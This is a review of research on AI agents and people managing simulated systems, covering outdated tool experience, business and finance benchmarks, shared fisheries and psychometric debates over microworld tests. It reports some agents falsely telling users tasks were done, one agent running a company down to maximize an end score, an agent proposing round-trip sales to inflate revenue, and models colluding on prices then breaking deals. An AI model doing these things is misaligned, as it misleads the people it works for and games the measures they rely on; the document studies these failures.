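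Describing the work in the history as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. In Staw's experiment, by contrast, responsibility for the first choice made the difference. The agents may have just continued the pattern of searches in the prompt, which they could do without giving any weight to past effort.

The researchers had also made up these histories. In an exploratory version, the agents did their own searching, but the first five result pages steered them towards the dead end. Many agents answered before they reached a fair search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopping too soon was a bigger obstacle than failing to switch. It reached a fair search in only 21.5% of runs, but switched in 79% of those.

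### When experience goes out of date

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a method that worked before stops working. An agent first used a tool successfully, for example to schedule a meeting by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The field's name then changed to "guests" without warning. If the agent used the old name, the tool accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants.

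In other tests, the meaning of a number changed, such as whether 1 meant the highest or the lowest priority. The table shows how often agents succeeded.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't explain what the numbers mean | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experienced agents mostly missed the evidence because they didn't look for it. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before acting, and after nearly every failure they told the user the task was done. Their behavior resembles the "ballistic action" of Dörner's participants, who gave an order and never checked the result. More experience lowered the success rate, which fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten when the documentation was complete.

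Some agents saw the evidence but didn't act on it. Outdated experience limited agents' success rate to 49% even when the tool's current description listed the new field. In a separate test, the tool returned the saved record after every request, which raised the success rate from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the record showed the mistake, but the agent didn't correct it.

Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check the saved result raised it to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, but required more than twice as many calls to the model. Relying on experience can therefore be reasonable when tools rarely change. If a tool changes once in 100 tasks, checking every result would prevent about one failure in 220 tasks.

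The six models, none of which was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result without being told to and nearly always recovered.

### Changing course too easily

An agent can also drop a good explanation because of a result that has no bearing on it. How far a result should change a belief depends on how likely it was under each explanation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the explanation is true / chance of the result if its rival is true)

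Suppose the shop's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that high prices are driving customers away and a 30% chance that a competitor is, so the odds are 7 to 3. If a week of poor sales is equally likely either way, the odds shouldn't change. If such a week is twice as likely when a competitor is to blame, the odds become 7 to 6. High prices are still the slightly more likely explanation, at 54%, so an agent that keeps it isn't ignoring the evidence.

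Researchers have studied this failure less in AI agents. In the gene-network probes, models often picked a cause when the result was uninformative, and DeepSeek V3 sometimes gave up a hypothesis that the evidence supported. More of the anesthesia residents failed by jumping between diagnoses than by fixating on one.

Xiao and Yu's results include two possible examples. The user's suggestion was weak evidence, since the user admitted to being unsure, yet several models became much less accurate after it. Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 percentage points for Luna and 40 for Sol, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often. MiniMax's accuracy may have fallen because the instruction also led it to abandon correct answers, but Xiao and Yu didn't test this.

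Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 8% to 19% of runs, depending on the model, the agent adopted a revised hypothesis and never tested it. They don't report how often the abandoned hypothesis was correct.

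## How well do AI agents run simulated companies, fisheries and economies?

Most AI agents lose money when they run a simulated company, and in some tests a short fixed rule did better than all of them. The best agents of 2026 sometimes make large profits, but the same model can go bankrupt in its next run. In simulated fisheries, groups of older agents usually destroyed the fish stock. It is still unclear how much of this was due to misunderstanding how the stock behaves and how much to failing to cooperate.

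### A start-up with $1 million and no customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run NovaMind, a fictional firm that sells software by subscription. The firm starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent makes decisions once a week for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the firm is bankrupt and the game stops.

The agent works by writing short programs. It can search a company database of 19 tables and use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, improve the product, add server capacity or negotiate with business customers. It has to pay for market research to discover some of the 26 customer groups.

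Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality that rises with the price. Suppose a customer wants a quality of at least 50 at $12 a month and at least 70 at $25. If the product's quality is 60, the customer subscribes at $12 but not at $25. The agent sees only that the customer cancelled. The price might be too high, the servers might be overloaded, support might be slow, or a competitor might have raised what customers expect.

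Many of the agent's actions have delayed effects. Product research takes days or weeks, customers pay on billing dates, and damage to the firm's reputation reduces sales only later. Competitors also respond to the agent, catching up quickly with general product improvements and more slowly with those aimed at one customer group.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times with the same seed, a number that sets the simulation's random events. The harness erased the conversation at the start of every simulated week and kept only the instructions and a memory file the agent could edit. The table shows some of the results.

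| Agent | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0 | 3 of 3 |
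| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – |

Only the top three models ever finished a run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. A model's best run overstates how well it does. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Avoiding bankruptcy is not a good measure either, because Qwen, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi never went bankrupt but lost more than 60% of their money in every run.

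### Why did a fixed rule win?

The rule charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and never changes these prices. It serves one customer group, spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group, and spends another $750 a day on advertising from day 20. It matches support and server capacity to the number of customers. It does no market research or negotiating.

The comparison favors the rule in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same seed that the agents faced and kept the best one. The rule also advertises in the most effective channel according to the simulator's table, while the agents had to infer the best channel from sales data. The $15.8 million is therefore what a simple policy earns after someone has already found good settings for it.

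Even so, the rule shows that the game doesn't require constant cleverness. Under it, the firm spends nearly $200,000 on the product and advertising in the first 30 days, most of it before the first advertisement appears, and then keeps going. Chen and colleagues also roughly estimate that a firm could end with about $2.2 billion if it won and kept customers in all 26 groups.

### Hidden information, forecasts and plans

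Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three weak models (Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20) on three kinds of behavior.

The measure of how well the models used hidden information was the share of advertising money for each customer group that went to the channel that worked best for that group. Choosing channels at random would put 20% there. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than that and the three weak models put in less, so the weak models had favored poor channels. The measure doesn't show whether they had tested the alternatives first.

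Every week, each agent had to forecast how much cash it would have four weeks later. Over the first four weeks, the two strong models made much smaller errors than the other models. Planning was measured by how often agents used the word "if" in their memos, and the strong models used it more. This measure is crude because an agent can write "if" without preparing for anything, but the strong models' memos did contain real contingency plans.

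These comparisons are between two of the best models and three of the worst. The two groups would differ on almost any measure of general ability, so the results can't show that these particular skills produced the profits.

The agents' programs are more direct evidence of how they investigated. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped customers by join date and plan, then counted how many in each group had cancelled at their last billing date. Among long-standing customers, 71% of those on one plan had cancelled, compared with 3% on another. An agent that looked only at total cancellations would have missed this difference and might have cut the price of both plans.

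### Narrowing early and revising late

Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 managed the firm differently in their best runs. Opus 4.7 narrowed its options early and, in its memos, repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect cash. Opus 4.8 tried many things at first and became passive after building up a reserve. Fable 5 kept changing its plan until late in the run.

Fable's best run also shows why saving cash is tempting. Its balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30, before the spending had paid off. An agent that judged its policy by the bank balance would have had good reason to stop spending then. If Opus 4.7 decided that spending was the problem without waiting for the results, that was premature closure. But saving cash is also sensible for a firm that is already failing, and the memos alone don't show whether the firm was failing before Opus 4.7 began saving.

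The fixed rule earned more than any agent without ever revising its prices or its target, so frequent revision is not good in itself. Fable's changes may have helped because they followed the evidence, or Fable may have done well mainly because it aimed 88% of its development money at particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. Customers add nothing to the score after day 500, so an agent can benefit from running the company down before then, though the owner of a real company would see this as ruin.

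The harness made a large difference. Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did worse than they did in the researchers' own harness, and took fewer steps per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions built into Claude Code and Codex suit software engineering better than management.

They also shortened the game to 50 days, and no model they tested finished with more than $1 million. They took this to mean that the models are weak at short-term goals too. The result could equally mean that 50 days is too short for the investments to pay off, given how far Fable's balance had fallen by day 30 of its most profitable run.

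### A finance chief with one move a month

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which looking at the company's own records takes time away from acting, unlike in CEO-Bench. The agent is finance chief of a consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month it may do one of three things: close the books, ask investors or lenders for money, or pass.

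Closing the books produces exact financial statements. Without them, the agent can check its cash balance, market data and raw or outdated records, but can't tell how profitable the company is or what it owes. The company fails as soon as its cash falls below zero.

Money is uncertain and slow to arrive. The chance of success depends on the market and on the firm's own history:

chance of selling shares = market rate × 0.75ⁿ

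chance of borrowing = market rate × (1 − 1.5 × (L − 0.5))

Here n is the number of earlier successful share sales, and L is debt divided by equity. The formula for borrowing applies when L is above 0.5. If the market rate is 60%, a firm that has already sold shares twice succeeds in selling more with probability 0.6 × 0.5625, or 34%. A firm with L at 0.8 can borrow with probability 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. If a firm asks when it has three months of cash left, the money from a successful request will arrive too late half the time.

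Only 16% of the AI runs lasted all 132 months. Failed runs count as zero in the average score. The table shows how the players used their turns.

| Player | Survived | Average score | Closed books | Asked for money | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 100% | $152 million | 94% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80% | $79 million | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26 million | 10% | 7% | 83% |
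| GLM-5 | 20% | $29 million | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20 million | 26% | 4% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20% | $16 million | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 0 | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | 1% | 0.3% | 99% |

Han and colleagues designed the game around a trade-off between looking and acting, but the agents rarely faced it. They passed in most months, when they could have closed the books without giving up a chance to raise money. The experts closed the books by default and stopped only four or five times per game to ask for money, so they gave up almost nothing by looking before they acted.

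But closing the books did not guarantee survival. Haiku 4.5 closed them nearly as often as the small Qwen model but survived far less often. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when the economy worsened. The experts survived partly because they had built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months. Both experts looked often and raised money early, so we can't tell from their results how much each habit helped.

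There are two other reasons to be cautious about the human lead. The experts have the same years of experience as the two people who checked the simulator's output for Han and colleagues. If they are the same people, they knew something about how it behaved before they played. The score also adds the firm's cash to five times its yearly revenue, without subtracting debt or the share of the company that new investors own. The experts raised $207 million on average and ended with $137 million in cash, which makes up most of their score. They were much better at raising money, but the score is weak evidence that they ran a better lending business.

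The results for individual models are also uncertain. Han and colleagues describe five runs per model, but five runs can't produce Gemini's 50% survival rate, so that figure probably comes from fewer runs.

### How two finance chiefs went bankrupt

In the first month of one run, GPT-5.4 noted that the firm had generated only $170,000 from operations in a year, while new loans had absorbed $52.1 million. It also noted that the forecasting tool assumed a lending rate that didn't match the market. It then ran the forecast without changing the rate, and when the result showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million, it dropped the concern.

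This was premature closure, because the agent could have rerun the forecast with a different rate. But the forecast was roughly right for two years, and cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, so the firm failed because the agent didn't check again, not because of its early guess. By month 54 the agent had decided that it didn't need to use its tools. In month 58 it described its cash as healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The true balance was $550,000, and the firm was bankrupt a month later.

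The harness may have contributed to this error. It erased the conversation every month and left the agent with its own notes, so an old number could stay in them unless the agent checked the current one. Printing the balance in every month's prompt might have prevented the error, though not the years of inaction before it.

Qwen3.5 397B used its tools constantly, checking market rates and running forecasts in most months, but it never opened the firm's financial records. It planned to grow the loan business by 2% and later 3% a month, but loans shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. It asked for money in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the firm ran out of cash.

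None of the game's three actions sets the growth of lending. The agent was apparently changing a number in its forecasts and treating the result as a plan for the company. Each new forecast agreed with the plan because the agent had built the plan into it. The agent persisted against the evidence, and it saw part of that evidence, since its cash was falling for months before it acted. An observer who counted tool calls would have rated this agent much more careful than GPT-5.4.

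### Vending machines and a real shop

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, simulates a smaller business. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this version's additions, including suppliers who act against the agent's interests. The main score is the average of five runs.

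Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700. After an uneven start, its balance rose steadily, because an agent that has found good suppliers and products can keep restocking. An agent therefore has less need to sit through losses in this game than in CEO-Bench. Chen and colleagues also object that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

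*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes another Andon Labs test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested an agent on the same kind of work in a real shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

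The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable in a second phase, with newer models and new tools, although people could still manipulate the agent. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Unlike most microworlds, the shop also tested how an agent deals with people who are trying to mislead it, which is why Claudius sold the cubes too cheaply.

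### Markets with several firms

Newer models have played business games in which other agents run the competing firms. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), the tested model runs a coffee roaster for 90 days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the five other firms in the supply chain. Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the tested model ($15,925), followed by GPT-6 Astra ($14,369) and Claude Opus 5.5 ($5,577). In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight agents run rival companies in one market for 500 days. GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-5.6 Sol second. Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 lost value. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), each of 15 models runs a cross-border online shop, and 51% of the runs lost money.

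All of these tests compare the agents with a fixed strategy, as CEO-Bench does, and the agents' relative performance depends heavily on how the researchers chose that strategy.

| Test | The fixed strategy | Agents that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Best of 24 versions, on the agents' own seed | 0 of 16 |
| CoffeeBench | Hand-written, using only what agents can see | 5 of 8 |
| CEO Arena | Chosen in a separate search over 75 simulated markets | 3 of 8 |
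| Business Arena | Best of a set designed by experts, using only what agents can see | 0 of 15 |

The Business Arena result reflects worst on the agents. The winning strategy had no privileged information, and it earned more than twice as much as the best model did on average. It is complex, keeping estimates of demand and profit for each product, updating them from sales, and using them to decide on prices, advertising and new stock. It won by systematically applying a method that an agent could have programmed for itself. In CoffeeBench, the rule's profit varied so much from run to run that a small difference between its profit and a model's doesn't show which is better.

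CoffeeBench also shows that a target can lead agents to raise a figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. When Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could record more revenue. Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

In *FM-Bench*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 15 models manage a football club for 20 simulated years, and every model completed all its runs. Of six people playing the game for the first time, four failed before the end, and the best finished level with the weakest models. In EnterpriseArena, the two people beat every model, but they were finance professionals working on a finance problem, so a human baseline is hard to interpret without a description of the people tested.

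The economies in these games consist only of several firms trading with one another. The agent never plays a government that sets taxes or interest rates, which would be closer to the role people had in Tanaland or Lohhausen.

### How people overused fish and lichen

When several people share a fish stock, each has a reason to take more than is good for the group. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, and it offers a simple explanation for overfishing. The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people would still overuse a resource if nobody else could use it.

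In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing industry, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. They still bought so many ships that their fleets were 60% too large on average, and the stock fell 15% below its best level. Since there were no rivals, greed and mistrust between fishermen can't explain the result.

In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes gave 48 people a harder case. Reindeer in a Norwegian district had already eaten most of the lichen they feed on, and the participants set the size of the herd over 12 years. All of them kept too many reindeer. They earned 29% of the possible income on average, and half earned less than 10%.

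Lichen is a stock that grows by itself and shrinks as reindeer eat it. Suppose it grows by 10 tons a year and the herd eats 16. If the manager cuts the herd by a quarter, the remaining reindeer eat 12 tons, and the lichen still shrinks by 2. A manager who expects fewer reindeer to mean more lichen will be puzzled, and may conclude that cutting the herd doesn't work. Moxnes thinks most participants had this kind of static picture, in which each herd size goes with a certain amount of lichen. The better participants followed a simple rule of reducing the herd about a year and a half after the lichen declined.

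Giving people exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level raised their average income from 175 million to 509 million kroner, which was still only 43% of what was possible. Explaining how the system was structured made no significant difference. People could use the figures to adjust their existing rule, but they couldn't work out a better rule from the explanation.

### Five agents and a lake

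*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested language models in a simulated shared fishery called GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the basic version. Each month, for up to 12 months, five copies of one model each decide how much to catch and then talk to each other. One other version replaces the fish with a pasture, and another replaces them with pollution.

The fish left after each month's catch double, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the stock doesn't shrink as long as the group catches no more than half of it. With 100 tons in the lake, the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each.

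| Month | Fish, if each agent takes 10 tons | Fish, if each agent takes 12 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 40, and the group catches them all |

If each agent catches 12 tons a month instead of 10, the lake is empty in three months. The safe catch also falls as the stock shrinks. Once the stock is down to 80 tons, a total catch of 40 keeps it at 80, and the group has to take less than that for it to recover. If every agent goes back to the original 10 tons in the second month, the stock will never recover, because their total catch of 50 tons is now more than half of it.

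In the original study, every model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that couldn't talk to one another overused it by 22%. Adding a short note to the prompt that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount made it last four months longer on average. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

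### Did they misread the lake or fail to cooperate?

*Cooperate or Collapse* suggests that the models couldn't simulate the long-term effects of greedy choices, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats this explanation for most of the failures. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the added sentence not only asks an agent to imagine everyone acting alike but also gives it the safe amount. That could have helped agents that were willing to hold back but hadn't calculated the amount, much as the regrowth figures helped Moxnes's participants. It could also have helped agents that knew the amount but needed a number the group could agree on.

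It is just as unclear why talking helps. Agents could benefit from making promises to each other, or one agent that understands the arithmetic could be explaining it to four that don't.

A follow-up shows that relations between agents can affect the outcome on their own. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept the fish and the rules the same and changed only a passage in the prompt. The passage described the agents' feelings toward one another, their trust in one another, or their responses to one another's opinions. With three agents, friendly relations gave a clearly better outcome than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

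This shows that hostility can ruin a fishery, but not that it ruined the original fisheries, where nobody had told the agents to dislike each other. Friendly wording helped some models and harmed others, compared with not mentioning the agents' relationships. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. All four models Shen and colleagues used were old by 2026.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose and vote on their own rules, including penalties for large catches and the removal of an agent from the group. This raised the survival of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five. Losing agents in that case doesn't show that they misunderstood or were selfish, because no catch could have kept everyone alive.

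Researchers could use Moxnes's design to separate the explanations by giving one agent the whole lake and keeping everything else the same. If the agent empties the lake alone, it has misread the system, and goodwill would not have saved the group. If it manages the lake well alone but five copies of it fail together, the problem is in how the agents interact. The same model might fail in a slowly recovering pasture because it misreads the system, and in a lake with easy arithmetic because of how its copies interact.

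### What sank the firm?

The cause of a failure is even harder to identify from a final balance than from an empty lake. If NovaMind runs out of money, the score is the same whether the agent settled on a diagnosis too early, chased a symptom or persisted against the evidence. It is also the same if the agent found the right cause and invested in a better product, but the new revenue arrived a week too late.

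EnterpriseArena scored both the GPT-5.4 run that stopped looking and the failed runs of Qwen3.5 397B, which kept running forecasts, at zero. A reminder to check the accounts might have helped either agent, but only Qwen needed to learn that its forecasts were repeating its own assumptions. Pan and colleagues argue that profit alone can't explain why an agent succeeds or fails, and built software that traces gains and losses to the actions that caused them. The software can identify which purchase lost money, but whether that purchase was a mistake depends on what the agent knew at the time and could have checked.

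An agent can also score well despite making mistakes. In the football game, Fable 5 scored about 95% as much as a program that could read the players' hidden abilities. But Wang and colleagues found that no model, including Fable, learned the market's true prices from hundreds of rejected bids. The models typically made about 30 offers for each player they signed, and every rejection raised the price the seller secretly wanted.

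## Does a microworld score measure the ability to manage complex systems?

A score from one microworld mostly reflects how well the player reasons, what the player knows about the subject, and how the researchers chose to calculate it. After a long debate about their own tests, psychologists have found little evidence of a separate, general ability to manage complex systems. Most lessons from that debate also apply to AI agents.

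### Why did intelligence seem not to matter?

When intelligence test scores failed to predict success in the early simulations, Dörner proposed that the simulations called for a different ability, "operative intelligence". A less interesting explanation was also possible. Each person had usually played only once, so each had a single score with a lot of chance in it, and chance weakens every correlation:

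observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the correlation between two equivalent measurements of the same people. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at a game is 0.5. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the game score has a reliability of only 0.2, researchers will see a correlation of about 0.21.

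In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018), 137 Berlin high-school students each ran two Tailorshop factories with different starting conditions. Their two results correlated at 0.67. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as 0.39, so chance can explain the low early correlations only if the early scores were much noisier. They may well have been, since the Berlin researchers had already corrected faults they noticed in the simulation a year before. *The Impact of Symmetry* (Zech, Bühner and colleagues, 2017) also attributes the low early correlations to design flaws and poor reliability.

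The correlation also depends on which intelligence test is used. In Berlin, success correlated at 0.34 with reasoning, but at 0.08 with speed on simple tasks and −0.03 with memory. A general intelligence score that combined these abilities with creativity correlated at only 0.22, because it included skills that don't help in running the simulated shirt factory. Süß and Kretzschmar also cite a meta-analysis with an average correlation of 0.43 between general intelligence and microworld performance. The correlation was 0.34 for realistic scenarios and 0.58 for very small systems.

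Researchers also disagreed on what to count as success. *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, by Sager, Barth and colleagues, reports that different studies scored Tailorshop by final capital, by profit along the way or by how the company's value changed, and often reached different conclusions. Scoring progress month by month penalizes players who invest early, because new machines lose value before they pay off.

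### A MicroDYN task, step by step

Some researchers responded to unreliable scores by replacing the single large system with many tiny ones. In MicroDYN, the most widely used test of this kind, each system has two or three inputs and about as many outputs, linked by simple linear equations. The player explores the system for a few minutes, draws a diagram of what affects what, and then has four rounds to bring the outputs to target values. A test contains around ten systems, each taking about five minutes. The PISA study of 15-year-olds used MicroDYN tasks in 2012.

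The stories are deliberately uninformative. A handball coach, for example, can give the team "training A", "training B" or "training C". The following made-up system is of this type:

next X = X + 2A

next Y = Y − A + 3B

next Z = 0.5Z + 2C

X and Y start at 10 and Z starts at 16. The player can work out all the links in five rounds:

| Round | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
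| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 2.5 |

The first two rounds show that Z halves each round without any input, rather than falling by a fixed 8. In round 3, A adds 2 to X and takes 1 from Y. In round 4, B adds 3 to Y. In round 5, Z would have halved to 0.5 but reaches 2.5, so C adds 2 to Z.

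For the control phase, suppose the system returns to its starting values and the targets are X = 18, Y = 15 and Z = 10. X has to rise by 8, so A must be 4. That takes 4 from Y, which has to rise by 5, so B must be 3 to add 9. Z halves to 8 and needs 2 more, so C must be 1. All three outputs reach their targets in one round. For the remaining three rounds, the player sets A and B to zero and C to 2.5, because Z would otherwise lose 5 each round. A player who switched everything off after the first round would see Z drop to 5 in the next. A player who missed A's effect on Y would finish the first round with Y at 11.

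People can solve nearly every MicroDYN system by varying one input at a time and leaving all inputs unchanged in some rounds. In one study, scores for using the one-at-a-time strategy and for knowledge of the system correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so the two scores were almost interchangeable.

### One shirt factory against two dozen small tasks

*Sometimes less is more*, a 2015 paper by Samuel Greiff and four colleagues, compared Tailorshop with three tests made up of small systems: MicroDYN, the similar Genetics Lab, and MicroFIN, whose systems switch between a limited number of states. Among the German university students who took part, the small-system tests correlated more strongly with one another than with Tailorshop. Greiff's group concluded that the small-system tests were the more valid measures of complex problem solving.

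Funke, Fischer and Holt had helped develop the small-system approach, but in *When Less Is Less* (2017) they argued that the comparison was lopsided because it set one run of one microworld against 28 small tasks. Greiff's group put the number of small tasks at 24.

Their main statistical objection was that Greiff's group had treated each month of Tailorshop as a separate test item. Someone who sets the factory up perfectly in the first month can do nothing afterwards and still score well every month, so twelve good months may reflect one good decision. Treating the months as separate items makes the score look more reliable than it is, and the analysis then corrects too little for measurement error. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.2 and the game's true reliability is 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.2 / √0.4 = 0.32. A researcher who believes the reliability is 0.9 would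 get only 0.21.

Greiff's group found a corrected correlation of 0.24 between Tailorshop performance and reasoning, whereas two earlier studies found 0.76 and 0.86. Funke and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the group's analysis had gone wrong. But the earlier figures are themselves unusually high. In a Berlin study where students played twice, numerical reasoning predicted success better than any other intelligence measure, with a corrected correlation of 0.43.

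The two sides also disagreed about what the tests predict. With reasoning held constant, MicroDYN and Tailorshop correlated about equally with science grades (0.13 and 0.12), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Funke and colleagues cite two studies in which Tailorshop correlated with job performance ratings at 0.22 and 0.29 after controlling for reasoning. The small-system tests correlated only weakly with income and days of training (0.14 each).

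In their reply, *Sometimes More is Too Much*, Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017) conceded that using a single microworld, two MicroFIN tasks and a narrow test of reasoning limited their study. They defended scoring by monthly changes in the company's value on the grounds that Funke and Holt had themselves recommended it in an earlier paper with other colleagues. That paper had found no correlation between one month's change and the next. This is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it leaves open whether the recommendation was sound.

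Greiff and colleagues also calculated how strongly parts of two different tests correlated, relative to parts of the same test. A ratio near 1 means the two tests are hard to tell apart. The ratios were 0.60 to 0.76 among the small-system tests and 0.24 to 0.45 between those tests and Tailorshop. This pattern remained after controlling for reasoning.

These ratios are good evidence that the small-system tests share something that Tailorshop mostly lacks, but they don't show that the shared ability is complex problem solving. Three tests that reward the same strategy would correlate even if that strategy were useless in a real company, and Funke and colleagues doubt that a consultant could restructure a business by varying one thing at a time. The comparison was also uneven because, as Süß and Kretzschmar note, it used knowledge scores for the small systems but a control score for Tailorshop.

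### Two kinds of causal thinking

Funke (2014), in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving*, had already argued that the two kinds of test can't be compared directly, because people find causes differently in each. In a small system, people can work out every causal relationship with a few minutes of experiments, and outside knowledge doesn't help. They end up with exact rules, for example that raising one control by 2 lowers an output by 8.

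Tailorshop players can't try each decision separately, because the original program asks for 15 decisions a month and they usually get six months to practise. They have to start from what they know about businesses. A player may guess that workers care more about wages than about other benefits, without knowing how much more or whether the effect levels off. That guess is right, since in the equations that Sager and colleagues recovered from the program, raising satisfaction by 0.1 takes 55 units of extra wages per worker or 80 units of social spending.

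Greiff and Martin (2014), in *What you see is what you (don't) get*, replied that nobody can establish a difference in thinking by examining the tasks alone. They cited an analysis in which people's scores on three microworlds correlated moderately, but no longer significantly once the researcher controlled for reasoning and prior knowledge. They also suspected that very complex simulations leave players little choice but to guess, which adds noise.

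That analysis is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure a general ability with large microworlds, since the scores had nothing detectable in common beyond reasoning and knowledge. It is less of a problem for Funke's argument, which is about how people find causes. Two players who reason equally well can still look for causes differently, one by running experiments and the other by drawing on what they know about shops.

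Microworlds may also be useful even if they do not measure a new ability. In a study of police officers that Süß and Kretzschmar cite, performance in two simulations explained 3.9% of the differences in job performance that the other measures did not. The corresponding figure for intelligence tests was 7.3%.

### What does a realistic story add?

A realistic story lets players use what they know. Before running their factories, the Berlin students took an economics test and, after an introduction and some practice, a test on how Tailorshop works. Success correlated at 0.36 with the economics test and 0.51 with the Tailorshop test. Once Süß and Kretzschmar accounted for this knowledge, reasoning had no significant direct effect on success. It seems to have improved results mainly by helping students learn how the factory worked.

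Süß and Kretzschmar also gave 152 university students FSYS, a simulated forestry company with invented names for its trees, pests and fertilizers. Knowledge of real forestry hardly predicted their scores (0.16, not significant), while reasoning predicted them as well as it had in Tailorshop (0.34).

A story can also mislead, as Beckmann's cherry tree did, or make the test measure something nobody intended. Girls in the Berlin study did worse than boys at Tailorshop (a correlation of −0.35 with being female) and on the economics test (−0.42), but the difference in reasoning was small and not significant. In the invented forest, the difference between men and women was negligible. The samples differed in age and education, so the story may not be the only reason the gap was larger in Tailorshop. Greiff and Martin also cite a study in which records of play suggested that boys did better at Tailorshop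 because they were less averse to risk and made stronger interventions.

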